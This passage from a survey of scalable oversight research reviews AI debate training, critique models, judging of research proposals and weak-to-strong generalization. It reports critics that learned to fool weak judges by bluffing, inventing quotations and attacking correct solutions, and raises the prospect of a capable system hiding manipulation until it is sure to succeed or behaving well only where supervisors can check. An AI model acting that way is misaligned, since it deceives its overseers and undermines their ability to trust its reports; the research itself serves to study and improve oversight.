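Debate did not work at first. In early runs without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe longer texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, add that the generator's accuracy collapsed. They also say the game favors the critic, which can tailor its attack to the solution it sees, while the generator has to write something that will survive any attack.

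The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and deducted points for every word over the limit. Training went similarly with all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game. The researchers did not report a longer limit that worked. Kenton and colleagues think the critic will probably learn to hack the judge in any debate training that doesn't restrict the players in some way.

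The length limit makes some flaws harder to explain. A critic can point out a wrong sign in 50 words but may need several hundred to explain why a plausible assumption fails, so the judge may miss that flaw. Irving and colleagues also wanted short statements, but they expected each debate to have many of them, so a debater could build a complicated objection gradually. In the main DeepMind experiment, however, the critic spoke only once.

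Kenton and colleagues tested the effect of adding a turn in which the generator could reply to the critic. They weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its output to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and wrote in bold type and capitals. The judge often believed it. When the generator could reply, the judge's verdicts improved, and accuracy came close to that of debates with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference. This is some evidence that longer debates can make up for a weaker judge. But the generator's replies were also full of capitals and accusations, so the extra turn did not make either side argue more honestly.

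### Why the two training experiments differ

The judge got steadily worse during debate training in Wells and colleagues' experiment, but not in Kenton and colleagues'. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the choice of problems. They say the model in the earlier experiment could already solve most of its problems and judge most of the solutions, so it had little left to learn. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of words), which weakened it artificially.

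Easy problems could well teach a critic to be dishonest, because when nearly every solution is correct, the critic has few real errors to point out and can win only by inventing some. But other results from the two experiments suggest that easy problems were not the main cause of the hacking. In the earlier experiment, hacking was milder with the judge that found the task easy and more extreme with the weak judge. At DeepMind, the critic dominated even on hard problems until the researchers limited how much it could write. When they weakened the judge, the critic fooled it despite the limit.

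The strength of the judge and the length of the critiques seem to explain more. The critics in the earlier experiment could write up to 768 tokens per turn, roughly four times the longest limit used at DeepMind. The experiments also differed in their models and training methods, so the comparison can't settle the matter. Repeating the earlier experiment with a 100-word limit would be a direct test, but nobody appears to have done this.

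In both experiments, a generator trained with a critic became more accurate than one trained against the same weak judge alone, and the critic learned to attack correct solutions.

### How the 2018 worries have fared

At least in these games, training did not make critics honest, contrary to the hope that nearly optimal debaters would be. Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because it earned nothing by agreeing. When they instead asked for the strongest case against the solution, the critic ended up behaving the same way.

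Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie. They compare it to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. If the critic lies, they write, "this would still be considered the correct operation of the debate protocol", because users will only see the generator's first answer. Their goal is more modest than that of Irving and colleagues, who wanted both debaters to be honest. The modest goal is reasonable if the critic exists only during training. But in the DeepMind experiments, one model played both roles, so the model that answers users has also practised arguing against solutions it may know to be correct. The researchers did not test whether this affects its honesty elsewhere.

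The results for generators are better. Kenton and colleagues instructed some generators to give convincing wrong answers, but with training these reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. The researchers call this a mild test, since a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one following a prompt. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of honesty, because a model may make an honest mistake or support a right answer with reasoning it doesn't believe.

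Theory gives further reasons for caution. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that small errors in a judge's feedback can disproportionately damage what debaters learn, and that cooperating debaters can sometimes learn better than opposed ones. Irving and colleagues had rejected cooperation because debaters might agree on a consistent set of lies. Even when the verdict is correct, debaters can usually choose among many winning arguments. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows how they could use that freedom to pursue other aims.

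Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by having generators play against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Both sides improved at first, and after about 40% of training the win rates were fairly steady, with no clear sign of cycling. But the cycle that Irving and colleagues described starts after both debaters have become honest, which never happened here. The critic was always rewarded for attacking, and about a quarter of the generator's answers were still wrong, so the critic had plenty of real errors to train on. A critic trained against a generator that is right 99% of the time might well lose the ability to find errors.

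The choice of protocol may also affect stability. Training for prover-estimator debate has to find a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds as well as possible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that developers could tell from Alice's average score whether training had worked, because the score would fall below a known threshold if she had no suitable arguments. Guan and Hou describe *When Debate Fails* (2026) as an empirical study of incentive misalignment. They trained language models to play this game on long reading tasks with checkable answers. Li and colleagues expect their protocol to be much easier to train because it doesn't rely on a Stackelberg equilibrium, but they have not tested this with language models.

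**Weaker models.** Whether debate produces a weaker model depends on the alternative. In the DeepMind experiment, it produced a better generator than training against the same judge without a critic, but one 2.6 points worse than training on true answers. Debate was also slower, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable and only half of each batch taught the generator to solve problems. Developers have little reason to use debate when they have true answers to train on. For other tasks, the evidence so far suggests that debate takes more computing time but doesn't make the model less capable. Irving and colleagues worried that debate could produce weaker models than training in a fast simulated environment that needs no human input, but nobody has compared the two.

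Judge hacking is a mild form of the manipulation that Irving and colleagues feared. Capital letters and invented quotations worked on small AI models, but none of these training experiments used human judges or tested whether debaters would tamper with the software. Irving and colleagues expected early attempts to be noticeable, for example because one side would suddenly start winning every time. This pattern exposed the critic in DeepMind's early runs. But a more capable system might wait until an attempt was sure to succeed, leaving no early attempts to notice.

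One proposed defence against judge hacking is a panel of different judges, since a trick that fools one may not fool the others. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three to seven AI judges, and none significantly improved accuracy. But the debaters had not been trained to exploit a judge, so the result is weak evidence about whether a panel would prevent such hacking.

No published experiment appears to have deliberately paired a strong debater with a weak one. The nearest evidence comes from preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which the generator kept improving but its critic did not learn. The results were no better than with no critic. This fits the warning by Irving and colleagues, but it seems to conflict with Arcadia's finding that an ordinary critic does as well as an optimised one. The likely reason for the difference is that a generator in training can learn to get past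 a particular critic, whereas one that picks the best of a fixed set of solutions can't. The study cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that oversight fails more often as the supervised system gets stronger, but it compared systems with their supervisors, not debaters with each other.

Speaking last has been a clear advantage in these games. DeepMind's word limit weakens the side that the rules favour. Irving and colleagues suggested simultaneous statements, and so did Wells and colleagues, but nobody has reported training debaters this way.

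### Questions without checkable answers

Both training experiments used mathematics because researchers can look up the right answers and see when a judge has been fooled. But developers don't need debate for such problems, because they can train on the answers directly. Debate is meant for work such as open-ended research, summaries of very long documents and decisions that involve value judgements.

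Judges may be much easier to fool about a literature review or a value judgement than about mathematics. A judge who doubts a calculation can redo it, and the DeepMind judge could solve most of the problems without help. Nobody can check a literature review or a value judgement this way, so a persuasive but unsound argument may be harder to recognise. However, the mathematics experiments may have put debate at an unfair disadvantage in one respect. The DeepMind judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and flawed reasoning sometimes leads to a correct answer. So even after the critic had exposed a real mistake, the judge might still have to solve the problem itself.

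Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on less exact tasks by training with small models and treating a more powerful model's answers as correct. The more powerful model would take no part in the training. This could show whether the DeepMind result holds outside mathematics. Researchers could not test the most capable model available this way, because there would be no stronger model to check it.

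## Whether checking work is easier than doing it

Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all need someone who can recognise good work without being able to produce it. Leike and colleagues assumed in 2018 that, for many of the tasks people want AI systems to do, judging a result is easier than producing it, meaning that it takes less labour or fewer insights. Recursive reward modelling also assumes that a model can learn what its users want from their feedback accurately enough. They thought this reasonable because most people learn to understand each other's intentions, and because models had already learned concepts that nobody can define exactly, such as what a cat looks like.

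If judging work is easier than doing it, people can train a system to do things they can't do themselves, because they only have to say which results are good. Helper systems can then help people judge results they can't judge alone, provided each helper's task is simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge. Leike and colleagues gave examples of such results, including machine code, the activity inside a neural network and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem. The gene's release is hard for helpers to judge too, because its effects are delayed. A helper would have to predict how the ecosystem will respond, which may be harder than designing the gene.

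They also suggested ways to keep the helpers' mistakes from growing. One system could propose a list of things to check while another looks for omissions, and developers could train helpers to look for and counteract errors. If the errors stay small, then by induction each new system would do what its users want because the system before it did.

### Where the assumption fails

Leike and colleagues made an exception for tasks with very few possible results, such as yes-or-no questions, because a person has to answer the question to check whether "yes" is right. They proposed asking for an explanation as well, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to write.

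They also drew support from complexity theory. Consider the problem of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. With known methods, the time a computer needs to find one can grow exponentially with the number of points, but it can check a proposed route quickly. Problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly make up the class NP, and most computer scientists believe that some of them cannot be solved quickly.

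The same example shows a limit of explanations. A route is enough to show that a round trip exists, but nobody knows a kind of short explanation that would show, for every network without a round trip, that none exists. It is similarly hard to show that a program has no hidden flaw, because no single piece of evidence establishes it. Recursive reward modelling deals with such claims by having a helper search for a flaw, so that the person only has to check what the helper finds. As in debate, a search that finds nothing is reassuring only if the helper is skilled enough.

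The analogy also can't show how many real tasks are easier to check than to do, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

Leike and several colleagues at OpenAI acknowledged a broader exception in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). They wrote, "Evaluation is not always easier than generation." To judge a plan for solving climate change, for example, people may need answers to complex economic questions. Judging those answers may in turn require predicting the effects of climate change, so the helper's task is no simpler than the original one.

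### Whether alignment research is easy to check

Leike and colleagues gave research as one example in favour of the assumption. They imagined training one system to run experiments and write a paper, and another to review whether the experiments were sound and the paper was clear, new and accurate. They argued that writing an excellent paper takes expertise and hard work, whereas peer reviewers assess papers routinely. Leike later relied on the same assumption in OpenAI's plans to have AI systems do alignment research.

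Bowkis and colleagues doubt that checking is easier than doing for much of this research, because human judgement is flawed and people could miss an automated researcher's errors. The danger is smaller when a benchmark is used to measure whether a method works, as it was for the automated researchers in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). But people still have to decide which measurements matter. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) adds that some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, are hard to turn into a number.

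If peer reviewers accept a wrong result, other scientists may still catch the error when they try to reproduce the result. Claims about much more capable AI systems lack this safeguard because nobody can test them until those systems exist, and by then developers may already be relying on the claims.

### Whether models can explain the flaws they detect

Saunders and colleagues studied written critiques as a simple kind of help. They trained language models to summarise what a passage says about a given topic, to label summaries as flawed or not, and to describe a flaw. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

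Evaluators who saw eight critiques alongside a summary found about 50% more flaws than evaluators who worked alone. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers recorded the flaw they had hidden. Evaluators found these flaws 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The critiques did not lead evaluators to accept many more bad criticisms, since the writers judged 71% of the evaluators' criticisms valid with help and 73% without.

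Larger models also wrote better critiques of their own summaries, even though flaws in those summaries were harder to find. But a model may detect a flaw without being able to explain it, just as a person can tell at a glance that a photo shows a cat and not a dog but may struggle to say why. A model like this could detect a bad answer but would give the person checking it no reason to reject it.

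Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities by asking how much each improves a model's answers:

- **G (generation)** is the average quality of a single answer.
- **D (discrimination)** is the average quality when the model writes N answers and its own flaw detector picks the best.
- **C (critique)** is the average quality when the model writes N answers and a critique of each. A person judges how serious each critique is and whether it is valid, and the answer with the least serious valid critique wins.

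The gaps between them are:

GD gap = D − G

GC gap = C − G

CD gap = D − C

A positive GD gap means the model can tell its better answers from its worse ones. A positive GC gap means its critiques help a person do so. A positive CD gap means the detector picks better answers than a person using the critiques does, which suggests that the model can detect flaws its critiques don't convey.

The main tests used two answers (N = 2). One measure of quality was how often people preferred the chosen answer to one picked at random from the same set, with a tie counting as half a win. On this scale, G is always 50%, and D and C can be at most 1 − 1/(2N), or 75% for two answers. The random answer is the chosen one half the time, which gives a tie, and a perfect chooser wins the other half. If D were 65% and C were 58%, for example, the CD gap would be 7 percentage points.

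They also used four artificial tasks in which a program could check both answers and critiques:

| Task | What a critique has to point out | CD gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a passage on one topic | Any flaw | Positive |
| Finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula (3-SAT) | A part of the formula that the values don't satisfy | Positive |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
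| Putting words in alphabetical order | Two words in the wrong order, or a missing or extra word | Negative |
| Answering reading questions (RACE) | A wrong answer and the right one | Negative |

The GD and GC gaps were positive except where a model couldn't do the task at all. The CD gap followed no general trend as models got larger. It stayed about the same on summaries, the most realistic task, may have shrunk on most of the artificial tasks, and grew on the reading questions. Saunders and colleagues concluded that large models may still have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not put into critiques.

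The measurement has biases in both directions. A person checks the critiques used to calculate C, so the model can propose a doubtful flaw and the person can reject it. The detector's judgements get no such check, which makes the CD gap look smaller and may explain the negative results. But the detector may also use clues unrelated to any particular flaw, such as the style of a writer whose summaries are often poor. This would make the gap look larger even though the model had not found a flaw that it failed to explain. The quality ratings for summaries also came from people, who had missed many flaws when they worked without help.

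People chose better answers when they saw eight critiques of each answer instead of one, but their choices apparently still weren't as good as the detector's. The task takes a person about ten minutes, so flaws in more difficult work might be even harder to explain.

Critiques have one advantage over a detector. Suppose many programs share a security weakness that nobody has discovered. A detector trained on human labels would learn to call those programs safe, as the labellers did. A model trained to write critiques that people find valid might describe the weakness, and a programmer could then confirm it.

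According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) later found that critiques also help people find flaws in model-written code, though critics sometimes invent problems. Saunders and colleagues had trained their models only to imitate human examples, and did not know whether larger models would still be better critics after reinforcement learning. In the 2026 training experiments, critics rewarded for winning learned to attack correct solutions.

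### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested whether critiques help weaker AI models judge stronger ones. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 test. A critic read the solution and could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, there was no critic, and the first model defended its own solution. Unlike the consultants in earlier studies, it never had to argue for an answer it would not have given.

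The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly even if most solutions are correct. The table also shows how many problems each model solved alone.

| Task | Debater (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
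| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger pair of Qwen models was 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

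Debate did not always help when the debater was better than its judge at solving problems. Qwen3.5-35B had a bigger lead over its judge in solving problems than Qwen3.5-122B had over its own, but only the larger pair benefited from debate. The benefit depended on how much better the critic was than an unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, not on how much better it was at checking solutions than at writing them. Even if Leike's assumption holds and a helper finds checking easier than doing, the helper may be useless if it doesn't also check better than the person or model it is helping.

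The judge also has to use the critique properly. In the two pairs where debate failed, judges checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken, and treated its objection as an opinion to summarise. Neither condition held in these pairs, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would have been enough. The researchers also warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

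Where debate worked, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critic could usually give them something definite to check, such as an input on which the program fails. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. But a failing input is particularly convenient evidence, and the researchers leave open whether critics would help as much in areas like designing scientific experiments.

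### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task where no program can check the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores.

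The test uses only the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about after the discussion. Researchers who had not taken part in that discussion agreed with the preference an estimated 77% of the time.

Models agreed between 41% and 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so only the best model, Claude Fable 5, was above chance, and only narrowly. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer.

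Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

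These scores measure agreement with expert researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. A model that disagrees with the researchers may have poor judgement or may have noticed something they missed, and the test counts both as errors. A model that agreed with them 77% of the time could probably replace some of their feedback, but it would also repeat any mistakes the researchers share. High agreement would not make the model trustworthy, because a model trying to win approval for bad research would benefit from knowing what researchers like.

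The researchers' disagreements may count against the assumption more than the models' low scores do. Before the discussions, and with judgments at every level of confidence included, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, about what guessing would give. Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading a proposal, which a discussion can correct. More careful reading would not settle the 23% that came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations, or the 21% that came from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count.

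However, Leike's assumption is about finished results, whereas judging a proposal means predicting a result. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The reader noted that Fable 5 also did little reasoning and seemed to have no web search, and doubted that this was enough for either to form a considered opinion. The ten researchers may not be typical of the field, and they sometimes judged proposals outside their own specialities.

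Models do better when experiments can show whether an idea works. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave them eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments for a separate coding agent to run, then interpreted the results. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same results, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But *TasteVal* sets the problem and the measure of success in advance, so a model can do well on it without being able to tell which problems are worth working on.

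## Whether weak-to-strong results carry over to superhuman models

Weak-to-strong training requires less of the supervisor than debate or amplification does, since the labels may often be wrong, but the student has to do more because it must work out what the supervisor was trying to teach. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues reported that strong language models can do this to some extent. They worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to align AI systems more capable than people.

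"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also named two differences between its experiments and the supervision of superhuman models that could make its results look too good. First, future models may easily copy human errors. Second, the models in the experiments had probably seen people's answers to similar questions during pretraining, their initial training on large amounts of text. A future model can't learn superhuman answers this way, because nobody has written any.

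### The 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues used models of many sizes from the GPT-4 family as supervisors and students, and tested them on three kinds of task. Pretraining the largest model took about ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest. OpenAI had not yet trained any of them to follow instructions.

| Task | What the model had to do | Share of the gap recovered by plain fine-tuning |
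|---|---|---|
| Language (22 datasets) | Answer yes-or-no questions about ethics, common sense, science and other subjects | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Find the best move in a position | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Predict which of two replies a person preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never more than 20% |

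GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on the language tasks when its supervisor was a model about as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The share depended on the size of both models. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median across the datasets was about 25%.

Larger students recovered a larger share of the gap on language tasks but a smaller share on chess. The chess result is discouraging because the method is meant for students much more capable than their supervisors. Burns and colleagues improved the chess result by training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the one that supervised it. In early tests, this helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

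Reward modelling is the task closest to how developers align models, since RLHF depends on a model that predicts human preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded from the weak result that RLHF will probably work poorly on superhuman models without new techniques. They recovered another 10 to 20 percentage points of the gap by first training the student on the conversations without labels for which replies people preferred. But they did not train an assistant with the resulting reward model, so the experiments don't show whether an assistant would learn to exploit the remaining errors, as debaters in the 2026 training experiments exploited their judges.

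### Rewarding confident disagreement

The best result on language tasks came from a change to the training objective, which Burns and colleagues called an auxiliary confidence loss. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weak label is the target that the student's prediction should match. With the confidence loss, the target also includes the student's own current answer, rounded to a firm yes (1) or no (0):

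target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's rounded answer

Suppose the supervisor gives a 70% probability to "yes" and the student gives 20%. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the student up towards 70%. If α is 0.75 and the student's answer rounds to "no", the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, or 17.5%, so training makes the student slightly more confident in "no".

The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the student learns mainly from the supervisor early on. Burns and colleagues also set the cut-off for rounding so that half of the student's answers in each batch counted as "yes", because about half of the true answers were "yes". This is practical only when there are few possible answers and developers know roughly how often each is right.

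The confidence loss raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the student was small, and Burns and colleagues noted in OpenAI's announcement that it did not work on ChatGPT preference data. The method relies on the student being right more often than its supervisor when the two disagree. If the student is confidently wrong, the method reinforces its mistake.

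### Whether students copy their supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues called the first disanalogy imitation saliency. A student that predicted every weak label, including the wrong ones, would do as well as possible on its training objective but have a PGR of zero. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, pointed out that weak-to-strong training therefore depends on the student not being too good at predicting those labels.

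The 2023 students did copy some of their supervisors' errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the first pass through the training data ended. Burns and colleagues measured the damage by checking accuracy against true labels and stopping training when it peaked, which nobody could do on a task without true labels. Compared with training to the end, stopping at the peak raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points on language tasks and by about five on reward modelling.

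Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. On yes-or-no questions, a student that made no mistakes would agree with its supervisor only when the supervisor was right, so a higher rate of agreement means the student made some of the same errors. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly on questions where the supervisor was wrong.

Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues saw this seemingly encouraging result as a reason for caution. They reasoned that a pretrained model may have difficulty reproducing a smaller model's errors, at least with limited data, but that future models may reproduce human errors without such difficulty.

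The researchers tested this by varying how easily the student could learn its supervisors' errors. In one experiment, the supervisors were simple classifiers that used only some of the features a language model had computed for a set of science questions. The student could use all of the features, so it was able to reproduce any supervisor exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate than its supervisors. The researchers then replaced the supervisors' labels with true labels, flipping enough of them at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. The student was much more accurate than these labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn and tend to cancel out.

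In another experiment, they made several sets of labels for the language tasks. Each set had the same error rate, but the errors fell on different questions, such as the longest, the shortest, or those a well-trained model found easiest. The share of the gap recovered varied widely between sets, and students learned the errors especially quickly when they fell on the longest questions. So the accuracy of a supervisor's labels does not by itself predict how well a student will do. Human errors are unlikely to be random, and some may be easy to learn. For example, the AI judge in DeepMind's debate experiments tended to believe longer texts, and a student could learn to do the same.

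People may also label easy questions correctly and hard ones badly. Burns and colleagues studied part of this problem by training models only on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on average, but on hard puzzles they did no better than before this training, or slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well across the whole test set. The chess result suggests that leaving hard questions out of the training data won't always solve the problem, even if every remaining label is correct.

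### When the student can see the supervisor's answer

Burns and colleagues also tried making imitation as easy as possible. They added a sentence to every question stating the weak supervisor's opinion of the proposed answer, then asked the student what it thought. The student could now match its training labels just by repeating that opinion.

| Training method | Usual PGR | PGR with the weak label in the prompt |
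|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

This is the most important of the imitation tests. The students came from the same pretrained models and had the same knowledge of the tasks as before, and the supervisors made the same mistakes. The only change was that the student no longer had to work out its supervisor's answers, and almost all of the gain disappeared. A high PGR therefore can't be due only to the student's knowledge. It also depends on the supervisor being hard to predict, and people may not be hard for future models to predict.

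Putting the supervisor's label in the prompt is an extreme test, as Burns and colleagues acknowledged. A future model would have to infer what a person would say, which could be harder than answering the question correctly. If so, training might still favour the right answer. Even with the label in the prompt, the confidence loss brought real gains on several tasks, although its average of 0.046 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The result shows that the method can fail completely when the student can simply copy the label, but not how well it works when imitation is easy but takes some inference. Researchers could test this by giving students hints that match the supervisor's label only some of the time.

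In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025) raised the related worry that strong students may behave well only where their weak supervisors can tell whether they do. They found that this problem grew with the gap in ability between student and supervisor.

### What the models had already learned from people

Burns and colleagues called the second disanalogy pretraining leakage. One of their datasets contains simple science questions, and the models' pretraining data very likely included similar questions and answers. A weak supervisor then only has to bring out knowledge that the student already picked up from human explanations. A superhuman model might instead have learned to recognise dangerous code through trial and error rather than from human descriptions, and that knowledge could be harder to bring out.

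"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" itself shows that the largest models needed little training for some of the tasks. Prompting them with five examples with true labels, without fine-tuning, worked about as well as fine-tuning on many of the seven tasks tested. With five weak labels instead, the largest students did as well as or better than students given plain fine-tuning on weak labels, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss was generally better still.

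One early reader of the paper objected that leaked knowledge probably explained much of the result. If five examples are enough to recover most of the gap, the reader argued, the supervisor is only drawing out what the student already knows. Burns and colleagues would accept that last point, since drawing out existing knowledge is the purpose of the method. The source of that knowledge is a stronger ground for objection. The experiments show that weak labels can bring out answers that people have written down many times, which is weaker evidence that they can bring out knowledge no person has. Burns and colleagues suspected that leakage helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning, in which case the prompting results would exaggerate the problem, but they had not tested this.

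The chess experiments show a related weakness in PGR as a measure of success. The models' pretraining data included many chess games, all by fairly strong players. After fine-tuning on labels from much weaker supervisors, some students were worse at the puzzles than they had been before any fine-tuning. Such a student can still have a positive PGR, because PGR compares it with its supervisor and not with its own earlier performance.

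Burns and colleagues used images to test weak-to-strong training without leaked answers. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The student models were trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels or captions. The researchers left the DINO models unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top of each, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images.

| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Accuracy with true labels | PGR |
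|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller DINO model (ResNet-50) | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| Larger DINO model (ViT-B/8) | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students beat AlexNet although neither had seen a label in pretraining, so leaked answers can't explain every weak-to-strong gain. The experiment shows that weak labels can bring out knowledge a model has never seen anyone express. But people can easily identify what is in a picture, so the result doesn't show that this works for knowledge beyond human ability. The experiment is also a weak test of imitation, because the DINO models had no particular practice at predicting AlexNet's mistakes.

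### Why pretraining matters

Two papers from May 2026 examined how pretraining makes weak-to-strong gains possible. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simplified model of learning in which each example is a list of d numbers and the right answer depends on a single weighted sum of them. To learn the task, the student has to find the right weights, which means finding one direction in a d-dimensional space.

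A student that starts in a random direction is almost at right angles to the correct one. With 10,000 dimensions, the typical correlation between the two is about 0.01. Yao and colleagues adapted an earlier theorem to show that, on a class of hard tasks, such a student learns practically nothing from a number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions, even if the labels are true. They represented pretraining as a search for the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. If this direction is close enough to the correct one, training on weak labels brings the student closer, and it can outperform its supervisor.

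The improvement eventually stops. As training goes on, their bound on the student's squared distance from the correct direction approaches

7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

Here φ is the supervisor's bias, μ is how strongly training pulls the student towards the truth, and δG reflects the step size and the noise in training. Doubling the supervisor's bias quadruples the second term. For three example functions, the theorem guarantees success only if the student starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the correct direction, depending on the function, but in simulations students succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees away.

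Yao and colleagues then tested real language models, using 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B that the developers had saved throughout pretraining. Smaller models, such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, supervised these copies in predicting which of two replies was more helpful or less harmful. The earliest copies, including about the first 15 of Pythia, did not beat their supervisors. Later copies did, and their accuracy then levelled off and fluctuated. Copies did better when a simple classifier could already identify the right answer from their internal activity.

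These experiments support the view that the student's prior knowledge matters. Part of the result is unsurprising because a large model that has barely begun pretraining isn't yet a strong student. The experiments also can't separate the effect of general understanding from that of leaked answers, since a model acquires both as it reads more human text. Yao and colleagues note that other theoretical work has found weak-to-strong gains without pretraining under particular assumptions, so their claim that pretraining is essential applies mainly to language models.

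Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how weak labels could elicit what a student model has only partly learned. In their mathematical model, the reward is a sum of parts, one per task, each depending on one direction. Pretraining has narrowed each direction down to a small subspace of s dimensions, but the student has not yet identified the direction itself. The weak supervisor is a small network that has learned one task well.

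They proved that the student can then find the direction for that task from a number of examples that grows roughly as s^(3/2), regardless of the size of the full space. If s is 100, this is on the order of 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The student also keeps most of what it had learned about other tasks, provided it uses enough of its neurons for them. In their model, ordinary fine-tuning can instead make the student forget tasks that resemble the new one.

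This fits a 2023 finding by Burns and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on weak labels and then trained a simple classifier on its internal activity using true labels. The classifier was right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier trained on the original model. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the correct answer easier to find in the model's internal activity, even though the model's own answers were less accurate than the classifier's.

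However, Awano and Suzuki's theorem shows only that a student can learn efficiently from a weak supervisor, not that it finds the direction more precisely than the supervisor did. This is less than the 2023 experiments seemed to suggest. Awano and Suzuki's own experiments used only artificial data. Unlike Burns and colleagues' students, their student also produces its own training examples, nearly all of them from the right subspace.

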